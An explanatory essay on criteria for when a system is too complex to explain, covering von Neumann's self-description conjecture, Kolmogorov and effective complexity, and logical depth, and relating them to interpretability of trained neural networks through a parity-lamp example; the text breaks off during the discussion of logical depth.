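# When a system is too complex to explain: proposed criteria and what they mean for interpreting trained neural networks

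## What is being explained: a system, its behaviour and how it was made

Some systems are easier to produce than to explain. Farmers bred wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was, and engineers now train artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, without being able to say how they reach their answers. Mathematicians, computer scientists and neuroscientists have proposed several criteria for identifying such systems. John von Neumann suggested that a complex enough object may be its own simplest description. Other criteria measure the length of a description or the amount of computation needed to make a prediction. These criteria matter for interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Every leading AI developer now has an interpretability team, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*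 (2026). It is still unknown how much of a large network such a team could ever explain.

People mean different things when they ask for an explanation, and a small example helps distinguish them. Suppose a hallway lamp has three switches, and flicking any one of them turns the lamp on or off. If the lamp is dark when all the switches are off, it is lit exactly when an odd number of them are on. Computer scientists call this rule parity.

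### Blueprint, behaviour and process

A system's blueprint is the full list of its parts and connections. In a hallway circuit with three switches, a pair of wires runs from one end to the other. The switch at each end connects to one of the two wires, and the switch in the middle either passes the wires straight through or crosses them over. Flicking any switch completes or breaks the path for the current, depending on whether it was already complete. To add a fourth switch, an electrician puts another crossing switch in the middle.

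A system's behaviour is what it does on every input it could receive. Suppose a lamp is lit only when an odd number of its three switches are on. The switches have eight possible settings, and a table showing whether the lamp is lit for each setting describes the behaviour in full. With twenty switches the table needs 1,048,576 rows, but the rule about odd numbers stays the same length.

A system's behaviour does not determine its design. A hobbyist could get the same eight rows from two logic gates and no crossing wires. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that two neural networks with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one from robust features of the input and the other from brittle shortcuts. The difference matters because nobody can test a large network on every input.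 Even with the lamp, someone who has tried seven of the eight settings cannot be sure what the last one will do.

An explanation can also cover the process that made the system. The hallway probably has three switches because it has three doors, which the wiring diagram does not show. For a trained network, that process is its training recipe, meaning the architecture, code, objective, learning rule and data that produced it. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that someone who does not know a model's origins does not understand why anything in it works. That is a strong claim, and not everyone in the field works as though it were true, since much interpretability research examines only the finished network.

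### A neural network that does the lamp's job

A neural network is a large number of small calculations joined together. Each one, called a neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant called a bias. In most designs, it then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The number a neuron passes on is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. While someone uses the network, its activations change with every input but its weights stay fixed.

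A network of this kind can compute parity. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026) prove in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* that one middle layer of N neurons is enough for N inputs, even when every weight into that layer equals 1. Their idea can be adapted to three switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Each of the three middle neurons adds up the inputs to count the switches that are on. Neuron A keeps that count, neuron B subtracts 1, neuron C subtracts 2, and any negative result becomes zero. The output is A − 2B + 2C.

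| Switches on | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The whole blueprint consists of twelve weights and four biases, sixteen numbers in all, including an output bias of zero. The way the network works is also easy to explain. The output rises as the count goes from zero to one. At two, neuron B becomes active and makes the output fall, and at three, neuron C makes it rise again.

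A person chose those sixteen numbers, but people almost never choose the weights of larger networks. They choose the architecture, set the weights to random values, and run a training program to adjust them. The program feeds in an example and compares the output with the right answer. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves every weight a little in that direction. For a language model, the examples are snippets of text and the task is to predict the next word. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) reports that this process is repeated trillions of times, on models with billions or even trillions of weights.

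Parity turns out to be a bad problem for this method. Peri and colleagues trained networks with 10 and with 16 middle neurons on inputs of up to 17 bits, showing them every possible input. Training did not find the exact solutions that their own theorem guarantees. Extra neurons helped. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show why one should expect trouble. For a standard network with one middle layer, almost every choice of weights gives the training program next to no information about which way to move, and the information shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs in the parity grows. The weights wander more or less at random. Unless the number of steps is itself exponential, the network ends up no better than useless. (A sufficiently contrived architecture and starting point can get round this.)

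A parity network is trivial to write by hand but, at any substantial size, very hard to train in the ordinary way. Image recognition networks are easier to train than to write by hand. "Easy to produce" therefore means little unless we specify the method, and any criterion that compares the difficulty of building a system with the difficulty of understanding it has to account for this.

### Why reading the weights is not enough

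The owner of a trained network can read every weight and record every activation. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that this is a complete description, but say nobody they know feels they understand how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They separately argue for studying the short training code instead of the large network it produces.

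The main thing missing from a trained network is a reason for each part. In the hand-made parity network, neuron B is there to become active when at least two switches are on. Ordinary software is similar, because a programmer wrote each line for a purpose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei contrasts this with AI systems, which are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Training keeps a weight's value because it reduced the error, but doesn't record what the weight is for.

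The parts of a trained network also don't divide neatly by function. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, which researchers call polysemanticity. Quanta Magazine reports cases where researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function, so switching the part off gave a misleading result about what it does. Many different sets of weights also produce the same behaviour. If we multiply everything going into neuron B by 7 and divide its outgoing weight by 7, the lamp behaves exactly as before, but the blueprint is a little harder to read.

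Anyone with a trained network's weights and an input can work out the output by hand, using only arithmetic. But a log of those several billion multiplications would be a description, which philosophers of science distinguish from an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates the difference with a bird guidebook, which may describe a species' appearance accurately without explaining anything a biologist wants to know.

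### Predicting, controlling, reproducing, explaining

To predict a system is to say in advance what it will do. A guest who has noticed that each flick of a switch changes the lamp can predict it indefinitely without having seen the wiring. One can also correctly deduce the position of a third switch from the state of the lamp and the other two switches, but the lamp is not the reason why that switch is up. Philosophers usually make the point with a flagpole, whose height one can calculate from its shadow although the shadow does not explain the height. A common diagnosis is that an explanation, unlike a prediction, has to cite causes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction within AI research, saying that most machine-learning researchers aim to predict, while interpretability researchers aim to explain.

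Control is making the system do what one wants, and the guest has that too. People often control language models without looking inside them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting two small open models to work a given concept into their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large set of nameable features, were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later brought them close to the level of a standard retraining method by choosing and labelling the features better, so their poor result in *AxBench* was partly due to the features used there. Even so, a person can steer a model with a written instruction without knowing how the model works.

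*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests whether being able to control a model's behaviour from one location shows that the location explains the behaviour. Earlier researchers had singled out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text, as the place where the model encodes truthfulness. Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at those 16 heads and made the model about as truthful as retraining all the heads did. But edits to 16 heads picked at random were often just as effective, and when they tried 24 single heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own. Successful control from a location is therefore very weak evidence that the location explains the behaviour.

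Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee being able to change it. A tenant may fully understand the hallway wiring but have no key to the hallway. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used a standard causal method to find where a language model stores a fact, and found that knowing the location did not help in choosing which layer to edit to replace that fact.

Reproducing a network takes the least understanding of all. Anyone can copy a file of weights, or run the training recipe again and get a network that does much the same job with different weights. Conversely, someone who understands parity completely will probably still fail to produce a large parity network by ordinary training.

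### Complete and partial explanations

A complete explanation covers all of a system's behaviour to a stated accuracy. The account of neurons A, B and C is complete and 100 per cent accurate. A partial explanation answers one question or covers some of the behaviour. For example, the lamp went out because three switches were on and somebody turned one off. Most explanations in science and daily life are partial. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that they explain by giving part of an "ideal explanatory text", which would contain every cause and law relevant to the event.

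The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for this view. First, it counts too much as explanation, since even the remark that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long gives us some information about the text. Second, a text with every detail might be intractable and full of irrelevancies, which would make it an odd ideal. The second difficulty seems more serious for neural networks, because the nearest thing to a full causal text is a log of every multiplication, and nobody would learn much from it.

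OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives examples of both kinds from small but real language models, trained with most of their weights forced to zero. One model has to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers traced this behaviour to a few components that detect the opening mark, classify it as single or double, and copy the type to the end. This circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task without it. For harder behaviours, such as tracking what type of data a variable holds, the researchers' explanations are partial but still predict what the model does. The quotation-mark explanation is complete only for that one task, and large parts of the same models remain unexplained.

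The usefulness of a partial explanation depends on the system. In the extreme case of parity, an explanation that covers all but one of the switches predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss.

### Three questions for any criterion

Whether a system counts as too complex to explain completely depends on which resource is limited, and the proposed criteria differ on which resource that is.

One question is how short an account can be. For a lamp with twenty switches, the table of behaviour has over a million rows and a network built like the one above has 441 numbers, but the rule about odd numbers fits in a sentence.

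A short account may still take a lot of work to find or use. For example, suppose only some of the thirty switches on a panel connect to a lamp. There are more than a billion possible sets of connected switches, but the right one is easy to write down once known. Someone who can operate the switches can find it in thirty flicks. Someone who can only watch while others set the switches at random needs a number of observations roughly proportional to the number of switches, plus some algebra, as Shoshani and Shamir note. Ordinary network training on the same observations may need exponentially many steps.

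Whether a system can be explained may also depend on who has to understand the account. A child who cannot yet tell odd from even can understand that each flick of the switch changes the lamp. On one view in the philosophy of explanation, the people who use an account must be able to recognise what makes it explanatory. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may use concepts for which people have no words, and Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that only a future superhuman intelligence could understand a network trained on a complex task. Under a criterion that measures only bits or computing steps, such a network might count as simple even though no person could follow the account.

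## Von Neumann's criterion: the object as its own simplest description

The suggestion that an object may have no description simpler than itself comes from two talks about computers and brains by the mathematician John von Neumann. He first made it on 20 September 1948, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, to a meeting of brain researchers and psychologists in Pasadena. He used "automaton" to mean any machine that acts by fixed rules, and he was willing to treat the nervous system as one. He went further in December 1949, in the second of five lectures at the University of Illinois, but died before he could edit them. The logician Arthur Burks published the lectures in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He worked from two sets of lecture notes and a faulty typescript of a lost tape recording, so the exact wording of the 1949 lectures is less reliable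 than that of the 1948 talk.

### What McCulloch and Pitts proved

Von Neumann started from a theorem that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had published in 1943. They left out the chemistry of nerve cells and worked with an idealised neuron that either fires or doesn't. If enough exciting signals arrive together (one or two, depending on the neuron) and no inhibiting signal arrives with them, the neuron fires one time step later. According to von Neumann, their theorem shows that a finite network of these neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be defined strictly and unambiguously in a finite number of words.

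For on-off inputs and a single on-off output, the reason is simple. Write out the table of cases. For every row that should produce an output, build a small group of neurons that fires for that pattern of inputs and no other. Then wire all the groups to one last neuron that fires whenever any of them does. Burks adds that a network with some memory and an endless tape to write on can compute everything that a Turing machine can. (Alan Turing's idealised computer has a finite number of internal states, and reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time.)

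One of the networks von Neumann drew at Illinois has circular preferences, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Some people had suggested that a mechanism that works with quantities cannot produce such preferences, because quantities always fall into an order from weakest to strongest. Von Neumann said that drawing the network was no harder than writing a sentence that says what one wants it to do. He thought the theorem ended the old argument that human behaviour is too subtle for any mechanism, because a network can produce any behaviour that someone can state exactly.

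Von Neumann noted three possibilities that the theorem does not rule out. Real brains may not use circuits like these at all. A network that produces the required behaviour might be too big to fit inside the organism. And some kinds of behaviour may be impossible to describe completely in words, a possibility that led him to his criterion.

### From triangles to the visual brain

Von Neumann thought that people can always describe any single piece of behaviour, though the description may be very long. He doubted whether they could do the same for all the behaviour together. A triangle with three straight sides is easy to describe, but people also see a triangle when the sides are curved, when only the corners are drawn, or when the inside is shaded and there is no outline. Each case adds a clause to the description, and he suspected that a full catalogue would be both extremely long and vague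 about borderline cases.

Triangles are a tiny part of the likenesses that people can see between shapes, and those likenesses are a tiny part of what von Neumann called visual analogy, the general ability to recognise that two things look alike in some respect. He told the Pasadena meeting that nobody could say whether a definition of visual analogy would fill thousands of volumes or millions. At Illinois he added the example of the Rorschach test, in which what a person sees in an inkblot depends on their whole personality and history.

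The human brain was then estimated to have about 10 billion neurons, and von Neumann assumed that about a fifth of the brain dealt with vision. On that estimate, a network of roughly 2 billion relays does nothing except organise what a person sees. He admitted that these figures were poor. Nobody had any experience with networks of this size, since the ENIAC, the large computer he knew best, had only about 20 thousand vacuum tubes. Still, the network is finite, while the catalogue of visual analogies might never end.

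In 1948, von Neumann suggested that a real object might "constitute the simplest description of itself". The connections of the visual brain might be the simplest definition of visual analogy, he said, and searching for a simpler one in words might be futile. In 1949, he made the point more generally, arguing that a description of what a simple automaton does is shorter than its wiring diagram, but that when a machine is complicated enough, it is simpler than the description.

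Later writers have stated the idea without von Neumann's caution. In *The Third Law*, George Dyson (2019) credits him with the second of three laws of artificial intelligence, that the defining characteristic of a complex system is that it is its own simplest behavioural description. Von Neumann called this a possibility and a suspicion, and did not offer it as a definition of complexity. In the fifth Illinois lecture, he said that nobody yet knew what complexity was or how to measure it. He also did not conclude that brains are beyond understanding. He still wanted a new logical theory of complicated automata, and expected that logic would have to become more like neurology to supply it.

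After the 1948 talk, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the condition that one must be able to put the behaviour into words. Von Neumann replied that people could quite likely describe the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system in 10 or 20 years, but that a network drawn up from that description would probably be much larger than the real brain, and possibly too large to fit into the physical universe. This is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which he treated the description as hopelessly long and the brain as compact.

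The two statements do agree that a brain is organised far more economically than a system built by listing what the brain does and making a piece for each item. The row-by-row method builds a system that way. For a lamp with twenty switches, half of the 1,048,576 rows are lit, so the method needs 524,288 groups of neurons. The kind of network described earlier for the hallway needs only twenty neurons in its middle layer for the same lamp.

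### Length and difficulty

Von Neumann made two claims in these passages and moved between them without saying so. The first, about length, is that above some level of complexity, a description of everything a system does is longer than its blueprint. A weaker version is the self-description criterion, under which a system is complex if no description of its behaviour is simpler than its blueprint. The second, about difficulty, is that talking about a simple object is easier than producing it, while in the complicated parts of logic it is always harder to tell what an object can do than to produce it. This amounts to a build-versus-understand criterion, under which a system is complex if producing it is easier than saying what it does or how it does it.

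An object can be simple on one of these measures and complex on the other. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, but anyone can quickly look up toss number 500,000. Turing had shown that some machines with short blueprints have futures that no general method can predict. An argument for the claim about difficulty therefore doesn't establish the claim about length, and von Neumann's appeals to modern logic have to be checked against each claim separately.

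### The appeal to Turing and Gödel

Turing had described a universal machine, which reads a coded description of any other machine and imitates it step by step. Von Neumann stressed that a universal machine needs only a definite, finite amount of complexity. Once a machine is that complex, it can do whatever any machine can do if it is given longer instructions, without needing more parts.

Turing also found that no machine can correctly determine, for every machine and starting tape, whether that machine will ever stop. In von Neumann's version, no automaton can predict how many steps another will take to solve its problem. Burks explains why by numbering all the machines and defining n(t) as the number of steps machine t takes before it first prints a zero, or 0 if it never prints one. A machine that could compute n(t) for every t could also determine whether each machine ever prints a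 zero, which Turing had proved no machine can do.

This result is good support for the claim about difficulty, at least for machines with unlimited tape. A universal machine is easy to specify, yet no general method can predict everything it does. But the result does not concern the length of a description, and this machine has a short blueprint.

Von Neumann based the claim about length on the work of Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 that formal systems containing arithmetic leave some statements neither provable nor refutable. He told his Illinois audience that, by a theorem of Gödel's, the description of an object is one logical type higher than the object, and so "infinitely longer to describe". A higher type is, roughly, a level of language used to talk about the level below. He admitted to twisting the theorem a little. The typescript has "asymptotically" before "infinitely",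 and Burks put a question mark after it.

Burks could not find the theorem. He considered the claim about the visual brain plausible, but the appeal to logic puzzled him, so he wrote to Gödel and suggested two candidates. The first was Gödel's famous proof, which assigns a number to every formula. One might treat that number as a description of the formula, but it can sometimes be specified in fewer symbols than the formula contains. The proof depends on this because it needs a formula that refers to itself. The second candidate was a 1936 result that some theorems have enormously shorter proofs in a more powerful logical system. Burks pointed out that both results are the opposite of what von Neumann needed, since the description is shorter than the object in the first and the higher level is more concise in the second.

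Gödel replied that he had never discussed the matter with von Neumann and could only guess. He thought the theorem in question was a different one, that no language can define truth for its own sentences. (If a language could, it would contain a sentence amounting to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it wasn't.) Defining truth for one language requires another language with more abstract terms. Gödel agreed that, in this sense, describing what a mechanism does is sometimes more involved than describing the mechanism itself. But he added that this implies nothing about the number of symbols, and that the relationship "may very well be in the opposite direction".

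The hallway lamp is an everyday example of what Gödel meant. Its wiring diagram shows wires and switches but has no term for an odd number. The rule for the lamp is short because it adds that more abstract term.

Gödel then offered what he thought was a better reading. No procedure can predict everything a universal Turing machine will do, so one might say that a complete description of its behaviour has to list infinitely many cases separately. The machine is finite, so the description exceeds it by an infinite ratio. This reading assumes that a complete description is one that lets us decide every question about the behaviour, a condition Gödel considered in keeping with finitistic thinking. He suggested that the universal machine might be the limiting case of finite mechanisms whose descriptions exceed them by larger and larger ratios, and said that this leads directly to von Neumann's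 conjecture.

The claim is rightly called a conjecture. A network of N on-off neurons with no tape has at most 2^N states. If its input stays constant, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so anyone with enough time can settle every question about it by running it. This may take absurdly long, but the network lacks the obstacle that makes the universal machine's description infinite. Gödel's argument makes von Neumann's pattern conceivable for brains and other finite networks, but gives no reason to think it holds for them.

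### A blueprint is also a description

There is a simple objection to the claim that the description becomes longer than the object. Someone who has a system's blueprint and knows how its parts respond can work out what it does on any input, so the blueprint plus a fixed instruction to work through it completely describes the system's behaviour. In any language that can express blueprints, the shortest description of that behaviour is therefore at most as long as the blueprint plus the instruction. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, makes this kind of comparison exact.

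A description can be much longer than the object only if it uses a poorer language. Von Neumann seems to have had such a language in mind, because in 1949 he compared the circuit with a total description of its functions "in all conceivable conditions", which is a table of cases. In 1948 he spoke of descriptions by the usual literary or formal-logical method.

The parity lamp shows how much the length of a description depends on the language chosen. One description is a circuit of gates, each with two inputs and one output that is on when exactly one input is on. The first gate takes the first two switches as inputs, the second takes the first gate's output and the third switch, and so on, which makes nineteen gates for twenty switches. Each gate takes 4 bits to specify which of the sixteen possible two-input gates it is, plus enough bits to specify where each input comes from. A table of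 cases needs one bit per row if the rows are in a standard order. The sentence "an odd number of switches is on" has 31 characters, at 5 bits each.

| Switches | Table of cases (bits) | List of gates (bits) | Sentence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 155 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 155 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 304 | 155 |

The hallway lamp's table of cases and list of gates reproduce von Neumann's pattern, with the table as the description and the gates as the object. With three switches, the table is shorter. From six switches on, the list of gates is shorter, and each further switch doubles the length of the table. At twenty switches the table is more than 3,000 times as long as the list, and the ratio grows without limit. Yet one short sentence describes the twenty-switch lamp and is shorter than both. Being shorter than its own table of cases cannot be what distinguishes a brain, because a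 lamp passes the same test.

Ordinary logical formulas fall between the table and the circuit in size. With only "and", "or" and "not", the statement that exactly one of p and q holds becomes "(p and not q) or (q and not p)", which mentions each of them twice. If we combine twenty switches in this way, pairing them as evenly as possible, the mentions double at each level and the finished formula contains 448 mentions of switches. A circuit avoids this doubling because it can compute an intermediate result once and send it along two wires. If a logician names each intermediate result, the formula can likewise reuse it and follow the circuit gate by gate, so the circuit loses most of its size advantage. McCulloch and Pitts' equivalence between networks and logic makes this possible for any network of their neurons.

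Only the modest form of the self-description criterion survives, which is that some systems may have no description shorter than their blueprint. This idea is coherent, but von Neumann's evidence that it applies to the visual brain was weak. He noted that people who try to define a triangle keep having to add clauses. Someone who had never met the idea of an odd number could fill in rows for the twenty-switch lamp for years and wrongly conclude that no short description existed. People may also lack the right concept for visual analogy, or there may be none.

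There is also reason to doubt that a brain's exact wiring is the simplest description of anything so general. Von Neumann told the Illinois audience that when surgeons or experimenters remove the part of a brain responsible for some function, the brain often reorganises itself and performs the function again. If different wirings can do the same job, each contains details that the job doesn't require. A description that left those out could be shorter, though it might still be billions of items long. This makes the literal criterion, that the object is its own simplest description, less plausible than a looser one, that the simplest description is about as large as the object.

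After the 1948 talk, McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint, whereas a psychiatrist had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine". People who study trained neural networks are in von Neumann's position, since they can read every connection. If the looser criterion holds for a network that recognises images, its list of weights is already about as short as any complete description of its behaviour could be, and a search for a much shorter one would fail, however good the methods. Yet Lillicrap and Kording observed that this list leaves everybody feeling that they don't understand the network. Von Neumann's argument doesn't establish whether the criterion holds for any particular network.

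### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann also proposed a threshold of complexity, an idea separate from his criterion, though he thought the two were in harmony. It came from a puzzle about living things. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, it seems, a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and the equipment to carry the description out, so complexity ought to fall from parent to offspring. But organisms have young as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann remarked that each view seems obvious when one thinks of the right examples, and that the two contradict each other.

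He looked for an answer in imaginary machines, because he understood those completely. Picture a machine floating in a reservoir stocked with about a dozen kinds of elementary part, such as neurons, rigid girders, muscles that contract, and devices that join or cut. Unit A can build any machine from a coded description of it. Unit B can copy any description. Unit C is a controller. It has B copy the description, has A build a machine from one of the copies, attaches another copy to the new machine, and cuts the two loose together. Now supply A + B + C with a description of A + B + C. It builds another A + B + C and gives it the description, so the offspring can do the same in its turn. (Burks notes that B has to make one extra copy if the parent is to keep a description as well.)

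The description is a separate component that B copies without interpreting, so it has to describe A, B and C but not itself. This removes the apparent need for the parent to be more complicated than its offspring. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copying to the duplication of genetic material when cells multiply. He doubted that real genes contain a complete description of the organism and thought they probably supply only general cues.

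The comparison extends to mutation. Suppose the description also covers another device, D, which the machine builds along with its offspring. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile, while a change to the description of D alters D, and later generations inherit the alteration. Von Neumann suggested making inheritable mutations part of the definition of self-reproduction to exclude growing crystals, which also make more of themselves.

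Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum number of parts below which automata can only make simpler automata, and above which they can make others as complex as themselves or more so. He guessed that this minimum was in the millions for automata built from one or two dozen kinds of part, but said he had no good estimate. His construction shows that a large enough machine can reproduce without losing complexity, but not that every smaller machine must fail. The minimum also depends on what counts as a part and as reproduction.

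*Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, a 2024 review of work on self-reproducing patterns in simulated grids, distinguishes the problem of how a machine can produce something at least as complex as itself from the problem of how complexity grows through evolution. It credits von Neumann with at least two explicit solutions to the first, but only an answer in principle to the second, with no detailed implementation. His own outline of the project had listed evolution last among five questions and cautioned that "efficiency" first needed a clearer meaning.

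The threshold compares a parent with its offspring, whereas the self-description criterion compares an object with a description of its behaviour. They also use different ideas of complexity. When von Neumann discussed the threshold, he used "complexity" to mean the "potentiality to do things", with the number of parts as a crude measure. A million parts thrown together at random would need a very long description but could do nothing.

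The self-reproduction argument even requires complicated machines to have manageable descriptions. Von Neumann saw no great difficulty in describing any automaton in a binary code, and he took the description to be only as complex as the machine. These descriptions are blueprints, whereas his passages on visual analogy concern descriptions of behaviour. A machine can be built from a blueprint without knowing what it will do. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* makes the general point that a universal constructor can build every structure in a given set, and that this ability has nothing to do with computing how other constructors behave.

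The threshold has recently come back into use in discussions of self-improving AI systems. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue by analogy that a language model could keep improving on its own only if it could form and use an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that current models can do so completely. They acknowledge that von Neumann never defined complexity precisely and that no single measure of a language model's complexity is available. For his original threshold, they propose the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton. The length of that blueprint would not settle how long a description of any larger machine's behaviour has to be.

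## Complexity as length of description

When von Neumann compared objects with their descriptions, no one had an exact way to measure how long a description has to be. In the 1960s, the mathematicians Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed treating computer programs as the descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a one-line program prints it. The table for a parity lamp with twenty switches has 1,048,576 bits, but its K is also low, because a short program can go through the settings in order, count the switches that are on, and print 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even.

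The definition also applies to behaviour if K(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns a network's output for any input, where f is the function from the network's inputs to its outputs. This gives an exact form of the looser version of von Neumann's criterion, which a system meets if the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour is about as long as its blueprint.

### Why the language hardly matters

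The lamp's table of cases was thousands of times as long as its list of gates, so the length of a description can depend on the language used. Vasiliauskaite and Rosas (2020), in *Understanding complexity via network theory*, distinguish objects that no language can describe briefly from objects whose descriptions are long only because the language doesn't suit them. Their example of the second kind is a square wave, which takes infinitely many terms to describe as a sum of smooth sine waves but can be described much more briefly with wavelet analysis.

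General programming languages avoid most of this problem, because a program can define whatever vocabulary it needs. For example, an interpreter written in C can run any Python program. Putting that interpreter in front of the shortest Python program for an object gives a C program for the same object, so K measured in C exceeds K measured in Python by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives this proof of the invariance theorem, which states that K differs between any two general languages by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. An interpreter may be millions of bits long, so K means very little for a lamp with three switches, but the choice of language makes almost no difference for a file of many billions of bits.

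### Why nobody can compute K

Suppose a million-bit program computed K for every string. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order until it reached one whose K is above 10 million, and then print it. The whole program would be only slightly longer than a million bits, but it would print a string that no program under 10 million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program computes K.

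Upper limits on an object's K are easy to get, because the length of any program that prints the object is one, but lower limits are hard to prove. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite a theorem of Chaitin's that every formal system of axioms has a threshold, and the system cannot prove that any particular string's K is above it. They note that the threshold is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models contain terabytes.

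We can still show by counting that most strings have a high K. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

The same argument applies to functions. A lamp with n switches has a table of 2^n rows, and the lamp can be lit or dark in each row, so there are 2^(2^n) possible lamps. With twenty switches, fewer than one lamp in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its 1,048,576-bit table. Parity is one of the exceptions, as is every other rule a person could state in a sentence.

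Rao extends the argument to approximate accounts. For almost every function of this kind, Rao's counting shows that any account shorter than about 18 per cent of the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for any account even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong, because copying 60 per cent of the table and guessing the rest gives errors on only about 20 per cent of the inputs. The 18 per cent limit is still severe, but it applies to functions picked at random, and nobody trains networks on those. Photographs and sentences are full of regularities, and a network that has learned to use them may be as exceptional as parity.

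### Random strings score highest

Kolmogorov complexity (K) has a defect as a measure of complexity. A record of a million coin tosses has about the highest K possible for a string of its length, yet it contains nothing to explain. The same is true of an untrained network with weights set by coin tosses. If K measured how hard a network is to understand, training could hardly make that network harder to understand.

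Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a repair called effective complexity, which in nontechnical terms is the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. In *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) made this definition precise. They imagine a scientist looking for a theory of some data, where a theory is a probability distribution over all possible data. A theory's total information is its K plus its entropy, which is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a typical outcome among those the theory allows. A good theory makes the actual data a typical outcome and has total information close to the K of the data. Effective complexity is the K of the simplest good theory.

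Suppose someone sets the three hallway switches by coin toss every hour and records their positions and the state of the lamp. After 1,000 hours the record has 4,000 bits. One theory is that all records of 4,000 bits are equally likely. This theory is short, but its entropy is 4,000 bits, about 1,000 more than necessary, because it misses the connection between the switches and the lamp. A second theory is that the record had to be exactly this one. Its entropy is zero, but writing it down takes about 3,000 bits. A third theory, the parity theory, is that the switches are random and the lamp is lit when an odd number are on. Its entropy is 3,000 bits, and it takes very few bits to write down. The second and third theories have about the same total of entropy and length, but the parity theory is far shorter, so its length is the effective complexity of the record. For a million coin tosses,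 the best theory is that somebody tossed a fair coin a million times. Ay and colleagues prove that incompressible strings always have such low effective complexity, and that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

McAllister (2003), in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content*, argues that the effective complexity of a data set is not uniquely determined, because somebody has to decide what counts as noise, and that decision depends on the investigators' cognitive and practical interests. An electrician reading the hallway record wants the rule for the lamp and would discard the times when somebody touched the switches, but a burglar reading the record of an ordinary household wants to know those times. Ay and colleagues build this choice into their definition by letting the scientist require the theory to account for certain features. A physicist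 who wants to explain the value of a constant of nature will assign the universe a higher effective complexity than one who regards the value as an accident.

Which differences between neural networks count as noise depends on the purpose of the description. Someone interested in average accuracy can ignore the differences between two networks trained with the same recipe, but an auditor looking for a rare harmful output cannot, because the networks may differ on the inputs that produce it.

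### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed measuring computing time instead. Roughly, the logical depth of an object is the time it takes to produce the object from its shortest description. The exact definition also considers slightly longer programs, because the shortest program may run for years while one five bits longer finishes at once. For a chosen number of bits z, the depth of an object x is the running time of the fastest program that produces x and is at most z bits longer than the shortest.

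A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them immediately. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than a command to print it. Bennett's abstract contrasts such trivial objects with the human body and the digits of π, which contain "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history". The blogger Jukic quotes the abstract in a post about neural networks.

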